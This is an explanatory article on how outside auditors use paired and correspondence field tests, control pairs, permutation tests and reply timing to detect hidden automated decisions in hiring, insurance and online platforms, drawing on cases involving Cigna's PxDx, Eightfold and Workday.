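# Detecting Hidden Automated Decisions From the Outside With Field Audits

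## What an outside auditor can see, and where the method comes from

In a field audit, an outsider sends an application, request or claim to a working decision-maker and records the response. Economists and sociologists developed the method to measure discrimination by landlords and employers. Researchers have since used it to study software, because employers, landlords, insurers, sellers and online platforms often use software to make decisions about people and often don't disclose it. A decision counts as automated when software determines the outcome, even if only in practice, in place of a person's judgement of the case. The auditor has to establish this without access to the code, records or staff.

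The American insurer Cigna, which administered Suzanne Kisting-Leung's health plan, refused to pay for her ultrasound scan on the ground that it was not medically necessary. In July 2023 she and other patients sued, alleging that a system called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) had refused their claims. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that the software compares the procedure on a claim with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it, and that doctors then sign the refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each over two months in 2022. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In its defence, a Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter to the patient and provider, and that no such letter existed for Kisting-Leung. She had no evidence to the contrary. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for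 the Eastern District of California therefore found, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), no genuine dispute that her claim had bypassed PxDx, relying on Cigna's account of its own records, which she had no means of checking.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. One of Cigna's medical directors had signed the letter, so the refusal looked like a doctor's decision. According to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed, the refusal had come through Cigna's PxDx system, and the medical director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

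### Two separate questions

An auditor may want to know whether a decision was automated, or which inputs changed the outcome. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one does not answer the other.

Over four years, Erin Kistler received automated rejections from PayPal, Microsoft, Netflix and other employers. According to American Banker's *Lawsuit calls out AI hiring practices that many banks use*, each of those applications had gone through a link containing "eightfold.ai/careers", from which she worked out that the employers shared a screening-software vendor. The link is fair evidence that Eightfold's software handled her applications, but it does not show why she was rejected. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and a second applicant allege that Eightfold scores people from 0 to 5 using information they do not know it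 holds. That information includes material scraped from social media profiles, according to the allegations reported in Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). If the allegation is right, Kistler may have been rejected because of information she never submitted.

An auditor can also identify an input that changes the outcome without knowing whether software or a person reacted to it. For example, an auditor might find that adding the word "women's" to a CV, as in "women's chess club", lowers the rate of callbacks, which are positive replies such as invitations to interview. Software can behave like this. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) mentions a 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise that word. A prejudiced recruiter could produce the same drop in callbacks.

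Judge Drozd held that Kisting-Leung had standing to contest the refusal itself, regardless of what produced it, but not the use of PxDx.

### Grades of automation

Whether a decision was automated is partly a matter of degree, and an auditor may face any of four arrangements. The simplest is a knock-out rule, which automatically rejects applicants who don't meet a fixed requirement, such as holding a licence, without scoring them. An employer can apply such a rule first and have people read every application that passes, so one vacancy may produce both automated and human rejections. In the second arrangement, software scores each applicant, but the recruiter still makes the decision, consulting the score alongside the CV and often departing from it. In the third, the recruiter follows the score nearly every time, so the decision is automated in practice. In the fourth, no person is involved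 at any point between receiving the application and sending the reply.

PxDx falls into more than one of these grades. Cigna told ProPublica that the system automatically approves correctly coded claims, which leaves no role for a person. A doctor signs refusals, but a former Cigna doctor said submitting fifty took about ten seconds. Cigna argued in court that this process satisfied the health plan's promise that a medical director would judge medical necessity. Judge Drozd did not accept that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

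In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is even an "algorithm". In Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025), a lawyer at the National Health Law Program points out that much of the harm comes from very simple rule-based programs, which some definitions don't count as artificial intelligence. The sophistication of the software matters little to an auditor. A decision is automated if no doctor weighs the software's output against the patient's record, whether the software is a lookup list or an elaborate model.

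Some of these grades are nearly impossible to tell apart from outside. If a reviewer overrules the score in one case out of a hundred, an auditor who sends fifty applications has about a 60 per cent chance of never encountering an override, and would probably not recognise one if it occurred.

### What shows and what stays hidden

The auditor writes the applications and so knows what they contain. This is an advantage over ordinary survey data, where the employer has seen things about each applicant that the researcher has not. The auditor also sees the outcome, how long the reply took and its wording, but each must be interpreted with care. An automatic email does not show that the decision was automated, since a recruiter may read a CV closely, reject it and leave the system to send the standard letter. Many organisations never reply to the people they reject, which leaves the auditor with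 no wording or reply time to examine.

An outside auditor cannot see much of the evidence that would settle whether a decision was automated. The auditor does not know who else applied, and where an employer ranks candidates, a rejection may only reflect a strong field that week. Nor can the auditor see data that the organisation bought or collected elsewhere. A fictitious applicant may have no such data, in which case the test does not quite reproduce what happens to a real one. The internal steps are also hidden, including which programs ran, in what order, and whether a person looked at the case. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in the Cigna case gives an idea of how much an outsider cannot see. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses.

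### Why one decision is almost never enough

Either a person or a program could plausibly have made almost any single refusal, so it is useful to weigh evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the decision was automated than if a person made it. An auditor multiplies the prior odds of automation by this ratio to get the updated odds. If the auditor starts at even odds and sees something 1.5 times more probable under automation, the probability of automation rises from 50 to 60 per cent, a change hardly worth reporting. Ten independent observations of the same strength multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and raise the probability to 98 per cent.

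That sum depends heavily on the observations being independent. If one overworked clerk with a rigid habit could explain all ten, they amount to much less than ten pieces of evidence. Repetition helps most when the tests vary enough that no single human explanation covers them all.

The exception is when the decision-maker discloses the automation, voluntarily or because the law requires it. Randall Rentsch, another of the Cigna plaintiffs, did receive a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims, though he says he learned of the practice only from ProPublica's article. Such documents are often missing. UnitedHealthcare denies using its nH Predict software in the way plaintiffs allege, and a lawyer told Bloomberg Government that neither side in that dispute can point to a clear notice.

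A single case also makes it hard to tell what drove a decision, because there is nothing to compare it with. No one can observe what would have happened to the same applicant with a different name or postcode, so field audits are designed to supply that comparison.

### From housing testers to sock puppets

The basic method is the paired test, in which an auditor sends two testers or applications, alike in everything relevant except one feature, to the same decision-maker and compares the outcomes. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed such audits in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. They wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and drew no conclusion about any particular landlord.

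Researchers extended the method to hiring by sending trained pairs of testers to job interviews, matched on height, weight, dialect and even hairstyle. But no two people are exactly alike, and testers who know the purpose of a study may unintentionally act in ways that produce the expected result. Pairs are also expensive, so a study can afford only a few, and one badly matched pair can change its findings.

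Correspondence audits avoid most of these problems. They are paired or randomised tests done in writing, usually with fictitious applications. Researchers in Britain were running them by 1970, but the standard example is an American study, Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent 4,870 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They chose first names that Massachusetts birth records showed to be distinctively White or African-American, and asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker CVs, and randomly gave one of each kind an African-American name. Employers' replies went to voicemail boxes the researchers had set up.

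CVs with White names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for those with African-American names. This gap was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. The names were assigned at random, so the gap can be attributed to them.

The same data show that a single test proves little. For 83 per cent of the advertisements, no applicant heard back. Employers favoured the White names in 111 cases and the African-American names in 46. An auditor who saw only one of those 46 would have concluded that employers favoured African-American names, but a split of 111 to 46 is far too uneven to be due to chance.

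Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that a better CV raised the callback rate for White applicants from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent, but for African-American applicants only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent. They suggested that employers facing a pile of CVs might use a crude shortcut and "read no further" on seeing an African-American name. They had a human reader in mind, which was reasonable in 2001, when most of these employers asked for CVs by fax. But a program that filtered on names, or on something correlated with them, would leave the same pattern. The experiment measured how employers' responses changed with the CVs they received, so it did not depend on whether a person or a program was reading them.

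By 2014, the black boxes researchers wanted to audit included search engines and recommendation systems, and Sandvig and colleagues sorted the possible audits of online platforms into five designs.

| Design | What the auditor does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reads the program | Firms keep code secret, and its behaviour depends on the data it receives |
| User survey | Asks users what the platform showed them, or collects their saved pages | Memory is unreliable, and nothing is randomly assigned |
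| Scraping | Sends many automated queries and stores the results | Queries may not resemble a real user's, and again nothing is randomly assigned |
| Sock puppets | Runs fictitious accounts to see how the platform treats a given kind of user | The accounts feed false data to the platform, with legal risk |
| Recruited volunteers | Has paid or unpaid people carry out set tasks on the platform | Recruiting enough people is costly |

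Sock puppets and recruited volunteers come closest to the paired test, because the auditor chooses which feature varies. Sandvig and colleagues thought recruited volunteers were the most promising, largely for legal reasons. They also doubted that code review could always settle what a system does. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, yet expert programmers publicly disagreed about what part of it did. To find out, the programmers ran an audit by feeding data into the code and watching the results.

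Housing audits sampled many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, but a platform audit usually targets a single company. Sandvig and colleagues compared platform audits to investigative reporting or a prosecution, and expected the companies to fight back.

The platform auditors did not have to ask whether a person was deciding, either, because they assumed that software was. Teaching slides from Penn HCI, at the University of Pennsylvania, describe the earlier audits as measuring humans discriminating against other humans. The slides' example of the newer kind is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google advertisements were 25 per cent more likely to suggest an arrest record beside Black-sounding names than beside White ones. Sweeney varied names much as the hiring researchers had, but they had assumed that a person was deciding.

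A large majority of employers screen candidates with software, according to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), and for many openings an algorithm makes or shapes the first decision about an applicant. A researcher who has the screening software can run the classic 2004 experiment directly on it instead of on an employer. An outsider who sends a CV to a company doesn't know whether software will screen it, so the same experiment, unmodified, will measure a gap between two names without showing whether a recruiter or a program produced it.

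## Designing a paired test when software may be deciding

In a paired test, the auditor chooses a decision, writes matched profiles, randomly assigns the feature under test, sends the applications, records the replies and compares them. Most of these steps need changes when software may be reading the applications, because it can miss a feature that a person would notice and can also detect similarities between the profiles that a person would overlook.

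### Choosing the decision

An auditor needs a decision that a stranger can request repeatedly and whose outcome the stranger can see. Job applications and rental enquiries fit better than insurance claims, which require a real policy and a real medical history. The auditor also has to choose which stage of the process to measure. A callback usually reflects both an initial screen and a recruiter's choice among those who passed it, so an earlier reply, such as an invitation to an online assessment, is better evidence of how any screening software decides.

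The easiest case is software that answers the enquirer directly. Elizabeth Richardson wanted to rent a flat in Wheeling, Illinois, using a federal housing voucher, but an AI leasing agent on the management company's website told her that it would not accept this source of income. She complained to Open Communities, a fair-housing organisation near Chicago, which investigated the company's properties in several states for more than six months and then sued Harbor Group Management, the software supplier PERQ and others. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) describes software "posing as a leasing assistant" that picked out voucher holders and gave them all the same refusal. Open Communities (2024) refers to an investigation of AI statements at over 100 properties, while WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate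 against renters using housing vouchers* refers to over 100 automated replies.

The parties settled in January 2024. Harbor Group agreed to two years of monitoring and promised not to refuse applicants solely because of their source of income. According to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*, PERQ agreed not to supply automated replies that unlawfully turn away voucher holders. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, and the case settled before the test evidence could be examined at trial.

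The alleged rule appeared in the replies, so the investigators did not need matched profiles to find it. They needed population figures to connect it with race, and Open Communities put the African-American share of voucher holders in Illinois at 78 per cent. Chatbots are also convenient to test. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* that testers can start a conversation as often as they like and compare transcripts, whereas they once had to rely on memory.

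When employers answer only with yes, no or silence, as most do, the gap an auditor can expect depends partly on the kind of job. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for new graduates in 2016 and 2017. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points below that for White men in management jobs, but only 1.7 points below in office and administrative jobs. Gaps were smaller where employers could screen on things they can verify, such as certificates and test results, which are also the criteria a program can most easily apply. An auditor who tests only jobs with rule-based screening should therefore plan for small gaps and more applications. However, the comparison between types of job was not randomised, so the difference may have other explanations.

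### Writing the profiles and assigning the feature

A recruiter who opens a CV sees the name at the top, but screening software usually begins with a parser, a program that copies the text into fields such as name, employer and dates. A parser may skip a page header, scramble a two-column layout or drop a section whose heading it does not recognise. Even if the parser captures the name, the system may keep it in the contact record and pass only the skills and work history to the scoring model. An auditor who varies only names will then find no gap in the model's decisions, and the test will not show how the model treats other signals, such as a degree from a women's college.

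Many application portals show applicants the fields that the parser has filled in and ask them to correct any mistakes. The auditor can check there whether the parser captured the signal, although this does not reveal which fields the model uses. The auditor can also put the signal in the body of the CV. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich review experiments that signalled immigrant status through education or work experience abroad, and sexual orientation through membership of a gay organisation. A model is more likely to receive such details than a name. But an employer may react to a foreign degree for reasons other than immigrant status, so the result is harder to interpret.

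Matching the CVs too closely can also spoil the test. A recruiter who reads fifty other CVs between two that differ only in the name may not notice the similarity, but software can compare every new file with every earlier one, and may merge the two into a single record or flag both as duplicates. The auditor therefore has to give each invented applicant a separate email address, telephone number and postal address, and to vary the wording, layout and past employers while keeping the two CVs equally strong.

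These variations make random assignment more important. Suppose the African-American name always went on the two-column version and the parser scrambled two-column files. The auditor would record a racial gap caused by a formatting fault. If the auditor randomly assigns names to versions and randomizes which application goes first, the fault affects both names equally and only adds noise.

### Sending, recording and comparing

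Earlier tests can alter the results of later ones. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues searched Google from an internet address in Boston for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The results included the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston. To find out how long the effect lasted, they compared browsers that had made an earlier search with browsers that had not. Within ten minutes of the earlier search, the two groups shared about seven out of ten results for the later one. After ten minutes the effect disappeared, so the researchers waited eleven minutes between searches.

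Auditors of employers have no such simple remedy, because an applicant database may keep records for years. A reused telephone number may link a new test application to one the employer rejected earlier. Test applications for the same vacancy may also compete with each other. If the software forwards only the ten highest-scoring applications, a strong test CV can push the CV it is paired with off the list. Braun and colleagues sent four applications to each advertisement and found no sign that they interfered with one another. But those applications are about ten years old, and an employer that now ranks candidates by software might give a different result. Sending only one application to each vacancy avoids this competition, but auditors can then no longer compare how two applications for the same vacancy are treated.

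For each application, the auditor should record the exact wording of every reply, any status change in the portal, and the time of each to the second, since the delay may be evidence of automation. It helps if the person who classifies the replies does not know which version each applicant received.

The analysis then depends on the discordant pairs, in which one application succeeded and the other failed. In hiring, the direction of these disagreements separates a real effect from noise, as the 111 to 46 split did in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Many online outcomes have no direction. For example, two lists of search results can differ without either being better, so the auditor needs another way to measure the noise.

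### Control pairs

A control pair is two profiles with the same value of the feature under test. The auditor sends them together and treats them exactly like a test pair. Any difference between their outcomes must come from something else, such as a distracted recruiter or a website testing two versions of a page. If outcomes differ as often in control pairs as in test pairs, the auditor has no evidence that the feature matters.

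Hannák and colleagues used this comparison to study search engines. They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had each user's browser run 80 searches through the researchers' server. For each search, the server sent the same query at the same moment from two control accounts with almost no history. The rate at which the two control accounts' results differed from each other was the noise level. Beyond that noise, an average of 11.7 per cent of users' results on Google and 15.8 per cent on Bing differed from a control account's.

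Some of Google's 11.7 per cent may come from a difference in connections. Google rejected encrypted searches that came through such a server, so the users searched over an unencrypted connection while both control accounts used an encrypted one. In a separate week-long trial, the researchers scored the overlap between two sets of results from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning identical sets. Two encrypted browsers scored 0.998, but an encrypted and an unencrypted browser scored 0.95. Google also disabled some personalisation on unencrypted pages, which would have lowered the figure. Control pairs cannot correct for a constant difference that the auditor has introduced, because they measure only random variation.

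To find out what caused the personalisation, the researchers created accounts that differed in only one feature. Their gender experiment used four accounts, with one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account as the control. They ran the same 120 searches from each account every day for 30 days. Across all the experiments, only being logged in and the IP address's location changed the results by more than the noise. Age, gender, browser type and simulated browsing history did not, though a month of scripted browsing is a poor substitute for the years of data behind a real account.

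Four of the same researchers applied the method to online shopping. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, tested ten general retailers and six travel sites in 2014 with 300 recruited users, running two identical automated searches alongside each user's own. On most sites, fewer than 0.5 per cent of products showed inconsistent prices. But the study found some form of personalisation on nine of the sixteen sites, and on some travel sites the differences ran to hundreds of dollars. One user saw a hotel at $633 that both automated searches listed at $565. The researchers could not attribute any particular difference of this kind to personalisation, but they could measure how much more often differences occurred than noise would explain.

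The travel site Expedia gave the most instructive result. In the experiment on operating systems, the control browser and its twin both reported Windows 7, yet the overlap between their hotel lists was only 0.4. Browsers reporting Windows XP, Linux and OS X matched one another exactly. Hannak and colleagues suspected that Expedia was randomly assigning visitors to one of several versions of the site and recording the assignment in a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. They tested this with a browser that deleted its cookies after every search. It moved between versions, and 62 per cent of its results matched the first, 21 per cent the second and 9 per cent the third. Two of the versions showed more expensive hotels at the top of the page. Expedia confirmed that it ran extensive experiments on its users.

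Without a control, an auditor could easily have taken this for price steering by operating system. Even one control pair might not have been enough. If visitors fall into the three versions in those proportions, two identical browsers will get the same version, and so agree perfectly, about 44 per cent of the time (0.62² + 0.21² + 0.09²). This happened in the researchers' experiment on user accounts, where the control matched its twin, so an auditor who had run only that experiment would have thought Expedia free of noise. An auditor can guard against this by using many accounts in each group and assigning the feature to them at random.

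### Randomised browsers and the permutation test

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, took this approach with a tool called AdFisher. It opens browsers with no history, called agents, and randomly assigns each to one of two groups. It then has the agents carry out specified actions and collects the advertisements they receive. In the best-known experiment, 1,000 agents set their gender to male or female on Google's Ad Settings page, visited 100 websites about employment, and then collected advertisements from the *Times of India* site. Google showed advertisements for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

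The hardware could run only ten agents at once, and advertisements change from hour to hour, so the researchers ran 100 blocks of ten and compared agents only within a block. They used AdFisher to look for differences without choosing particular advertisements in advance. It trained a classifier, a program that predicts an agent's group from the advertisements the agent received, on 900 of the agents and tested it on the other 100. The classifier was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Testing on separate agents matters because a search through thousands of advertisements will find some that differ between the groups by luck.

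Standard significance tests assume independent observations, which this experiment did not have. All the agents drew on the same pool of advertisements and the same advertisers' budgets, so showing an advertisement to one agent could leave less money for showing it to another. Datta and colleagues used a permutation test, which does not assume independence. If the gender setting has no effect, every agent would have received the same advertisements whichever gender label it carried, however much the agents affected one another. The analyst can therefore shuffle the labels repeatedly and recalculate the difference between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

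There are 252 ways to assign the labels in a block of ten agents with five in each group. AdFisher's test set had ten such blocks, which allow about 10²⁴ assignments, so the program sampled a million of them. After adjustment for the other gender experiments, the p-value was below 0.00005.

The test shows that the setting had an effect, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. If the male agents used up the coaching service's budget, the female agents might have seen more of its advertisements had they been browsing alone. CVs competing for a fixed number of interviews can affect one another in the same way. The finding was also unstable. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July 2014, two months later, the coaching advertisements appeared 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male agents, but the overall difference between the groups was no longer significant.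 The researchers also could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible.

### The pass-mark objection

Even a randomised paired test is open to an objection that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised in 1993. They argued that if the qualities a CV does not show vary more in one group than in the other, the test can show discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists. This can happen even if the two groups are equal on average in everything, including those hidden qualities. Neumark sets out the argument formally in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

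Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose apparent ability exceeds 70 points. A weak CV is worth 60 points and a strong one 80. Hidden qualities add or subtract something, with an average of zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 10 points in group A and 5 in group B. With a weak CV, an applicant needs hidden qualities worth more than 10 points. That is one standard deviation above average in group A but two in group B, so group A clears the mark far more often. In a written test the employer cannot see the hidden qualities and has to guess, but an employer who knows how much they vary in each group will guess accordingly. Treating the chance of clearing the mark as the callback rate gives these figures:

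| CV | Group B | Group A, equal treatment | Group A, 10-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (60 points) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Strong (80 points) | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50.0% |

When the employer treats both groups equally, an auditor who sends weak CVs will report discrimination against group B, and one who sends strong CVs will report discrimination against group A. In the last column, the employer takes 10 points off every applicant from group A, but the auditor who sends weak CVs finds identical callback rates and reports no discrimination.

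Neumark's correction requires CVs of more than one quality. It converts the callback rates back into standard deviations from the pass mark. In the last column, the better CV moves group A from two standard deviations below the mark to exactly on it, and group B from two below to two above. If a better CV is worth the same to both groups, group A's hidden qualities must vary twice as much, because the same improvement moves group A half as many standard deviations. Doubling group A's figures puts both groups on one scale, with A at −4 and 0 and B at −2 and +2. Group A is two units behind at both levels. The auditor would not know how many points that represents, but could report that belonging to group A lowers an applicant's score by half as much as the better CV raises it.

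The method assumes that hidden qualities follow a normal distribution and that a qualification counts equally in both groups, which researchers can partly check if they vary several qualifications. Neumark and Rich found only ten studies with suitable data among more than 80 experiments since 2000, and applied the correction to them. In the four housing studies, the estimates of discrimination held up. In the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of these changes may have occurred only because the corrected estimates are less precise.

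Random assignment shows whether changing the name changed the outcome for the CVs in the test, so the objection does not apply to that question. It does apply when the auditor infers a general penalty from CVs of a single quality.

The objection is much weaker when software applies a fixed threshold. A program that scores only the submitted file does not take into account qualities the file leaves out, and two identical files should get the same score, or nearly the same if a language model does the scoring. But the pass mark becomes a bigger problem. Suppose the program deducts three points for some feature and passes every CV that scores 70 or more. A CV worth 60 fails and one worth 80 passes, with or without the feature. A CV worth 71 passes without the feature and fails with it. An auditor who sends only CVs worth 80 will therefore find no difference in treatment, while one who sends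 only CVs worth 71 will find that every CV with the feature is rejected. Auditors can avoid this by using CVs that span a wide range of quality, which Neumark's method requires anyway.

Hidden variation can return if the employer trained the model on recruiters' past decisions, because the model may have learned their guesses. The model may also have learned to give a qualification more weight in one group than in the other, which breaks the assumption behind the correction. Braun and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in data from when people made the decisions. Two randomly assigned credentials narrowed the callback gap between White men and other applicants by 4.1 and 3.7 percentage points in jobs with more structured screening, but did not change the gap in jobs that left more to judgement.

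### How testers get noticed

Online platforms look for automated visitors, so the researchers who built test accounts tried to make them seem ordinary. Hannák and colleagues gave each account its own name and picture, opened its welcome emails and used software that behaved like a full browser. As far as they knew, neither Google nor Microsoft flagged any account. In the shopping study, Hannak and colleagues spaced their searches a minute apart to avoid setting off security measures. Datta and colleagues ran all of AdFisher's agents from one internet address, and acknowledged that Google might have recognised this and served the agents differently.

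The popularity of CV experiments was already a concern before the recent wave of fraud gave employers more reason to be suspicious. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, cite a count of 90 CV experiments on labour-market discrimination between 2005 and 2016, many of them on the same job boards. They warn that employers might learn to distrust the kind of CV that researchers send, which would also harm real applicants with similar CVs.

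Since 2025, employers have been screening for fake candidates for reasons unrelated to research. Language models make it easy to send tailored CVs in bulk, some candidates have altered their faces in video interviews, and US prosecutors have brought cases over North Korean workers who took remote jobs under false identities. Some employers now ask for an identity document and a live photograph, check whether a telephone number or professional profile has any history, or insist on meeting in person. An invented applicant cannot pass most of these checks, and supplying a forged document would raise legal problems well beyond those of a false name on a CV. The earlier an employer makes these checks, the less of the hiring process an audit can test with fictitious applications.

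An employer that detects fake applications can ruin a study if the auditor doesn't notice. If the employer discards both applications in a pair, the auditor records equal treatment. Control pairs don't reveal the problem, because their results also match perfectly. A fraud filter that catches one group of names more often would produce a gap that the auditor would probably attribute to the hiring software. That gap might still be worth knowing about, since real people with those names would face the same filter. Auditors can check for detection by including some applications from real, consenting people whose histories an employer can verify. If these applicants get replies at a normal rate and the invented ones get none, the employer has probably spotted the test.

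### Designs without deception

An auditor can avoid inventing people by recruiting volunteers, whose real accounts, purchase histories and identity documents can pass checks that an invented applicant would fail. But the auditor then loses most of the control over what varies. In the shopping study, Hannak and colleagues found that some recruited users saw different prices on several sites, but they couldn't tell why because the users differed in too many ways at once. They had to use fake accounts to test particular causes. In hiring, a volunteer cannot truthfully claim another degree or ethnic background, but the auditor can still randomise which true details the volunteer leaves out, such as a club membership or a graduation date.

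Kessler and colleagues ran a CV experiment without deceiving employers. They invited employers who recruited at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 40 CVs that the employers knew were hypothetical. Each employer received the CVs of ten real students matched to its ratings, which gave it a reason to answer honestly. The researchers built the hypothetical CVs from pieces of real ones, used ten layouts, and randomised grades, work experience, skills, race and gender. Employers rated from 1 to 10 how much they would like to hire each candidate and, separately, how likely the candidate was to accept. Callbacks mix the two, because an employer may not contact a strong candidate who seems likely to refuse.

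On average, the employers were no more or less interested in women and minority candidates than in other candidates. Those hiring for science, engineering and mathematics showed some signs of discrimination against White women and minority men. Employers also thought White women were less likely than White men to accept an offer, so White women could get fewer callbacks even when employers were equally interested in them.

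The employers were rating CVs rather than making hiring decisions, and the researchers could not be sure that they read hypothetical CVs as carefully as real ones. The employers also knew that research was taking place, although the invitation presented the exercise mainly as a recruitment tool. An attempt to repeat the study at the University of Pittsburgh largely failed because employers there needed particular degree subjects and immediately ruled out many of the CVs. In addition, the employers rated the CVs on the researchers' own survey page, bypassing any software that screens their real applicants. The method can therefore show which candidates a recruiter prefers, but not whether a program would have rejected them first.

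## Timing and speed of response as evidence of automation

Derek Mobley applied to the insurer Unum for a customer-service job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m. The application was one of more than a hundred, all unsuccessful, that he had made since 2017 through Workday, an American vendor whose software runs the job pages of thousands of employers. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate against applicants who are African-American, over forty or disabled.

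In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of Mobley's case to go ahead. She accepted that rejection emails in the middle of the night supported a "plausible inference that the decision was automated". Mobley had received other rejections outside business hours, but Unum's is the only one for which her order gives both the application and rejection times.

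At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and reads them in his favour. The claim has to amount to more than a "sheer possibility", but it need not be probable. Judge Lin therefore did not find that software had rejected Mobley, or even that it probably had. She also relied on more than timing. Workday's website advertised that its product could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and Mobley had failed to get a job at Hewlett Packard that, he alleged, matched the one he was already doing there as a contractor.

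She also treated the timing as evidence that the software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications. Timing is much weaker evidence of that, because a program that rejects everyone without a required certificate replies just as fast as one that has learned to reject older applicants.

### Other explanations for a fast rejection

Unum may have used a knock-out rule. See and Tyman (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday*, suggest that the quick rejection may have come from an employer's own minimum requirements, which Workday's system merely applied. That would still be an automated decision, but the source of the criteria would matter a great deal in court. Judge Lin compared software that only applies an employer's criteria to a spreadsheet, whose maker is not responsible for how a customer sorts it. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) excluded from the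 collective applicants whom the system had screened only on employer-chosen criteria. A rule and a learned score can both produce an answer almost instantly, so reply times cannot distinguish them. An auditor would need probes, which are features added to a test application because software and people are expected to react to them differently.

The time on an email shows when a system sent it, which may be long after someone made the decision. If a system sends its messages in batches, a rejection that a recruiter entered at 4 p.m. may go out at 2 a.m. Batching cannot easily explain Unum's email, because Mobley had not yet applied the previous afternoon. But if a recruiter had filled the job that day and closed the vacancy, an overnight program might have rejected everyone left in the queue, including someone who had applied an hour earlier. In that case, software would have sent the rejection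 without any person or program assessing Mobley.

A response sent at 1:50 a.m. New York time may also have come from a person during working hours. A large employer may have recruitment staff or contractors abroad, and for most of the year 1:50 a.m. in New York is 1:50 p.m. in Manila.

A slow reply is poor evidence that a person made the decision. Some recruitment systems let employers delay a rejection for a day or more so that it does not seem hasty. Hewlett Packard rejected Mobley the month after he applied, though that application had also gone through Workday's platform.

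Unlike Mobley, who applied when it suited him, an auditor can test several of these explanations by submitting similar applications at random hours over several weeks, including weekends and public holidays. If software replies as soon as it has processed a file, the delay will be about the same at any hour. If the system sends replies in a nightly batch, the delay will range from minutes for applications that arrive just before the batch to nearly a day for those that arrive just after it. Replies from staff in Manila would follow a working day shifted by about twelve hours, with gaps at weekends and on Philippine holidays.

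### Where the case stands

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. A ruling in March 2026 confirmed that job applicants can bring this kind of claim. It also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not allege that the software could have detected either condition, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June the judge let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software detects illness through proxies, which are inputs, such as gaps in employment, that carry information about a characteristic the software does not use directly. Workday told Reuters that the allegations were false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions, according to the Reuters report published in Claims Journal as *Workday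 Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether software rejected Mobley or anyone else in the case.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed AI features and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, a rejection on its own is no evidence that those features were in use. The two groups could still have rejected people at different rates or speeds, and an employer that leaves the AI features off can still apply knock-out rules. But the comparison is a good one, and the lawyers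 could extend it to timing. If fast night-time rejections were equally common in both groups, they would not be evidence of the AI features either.

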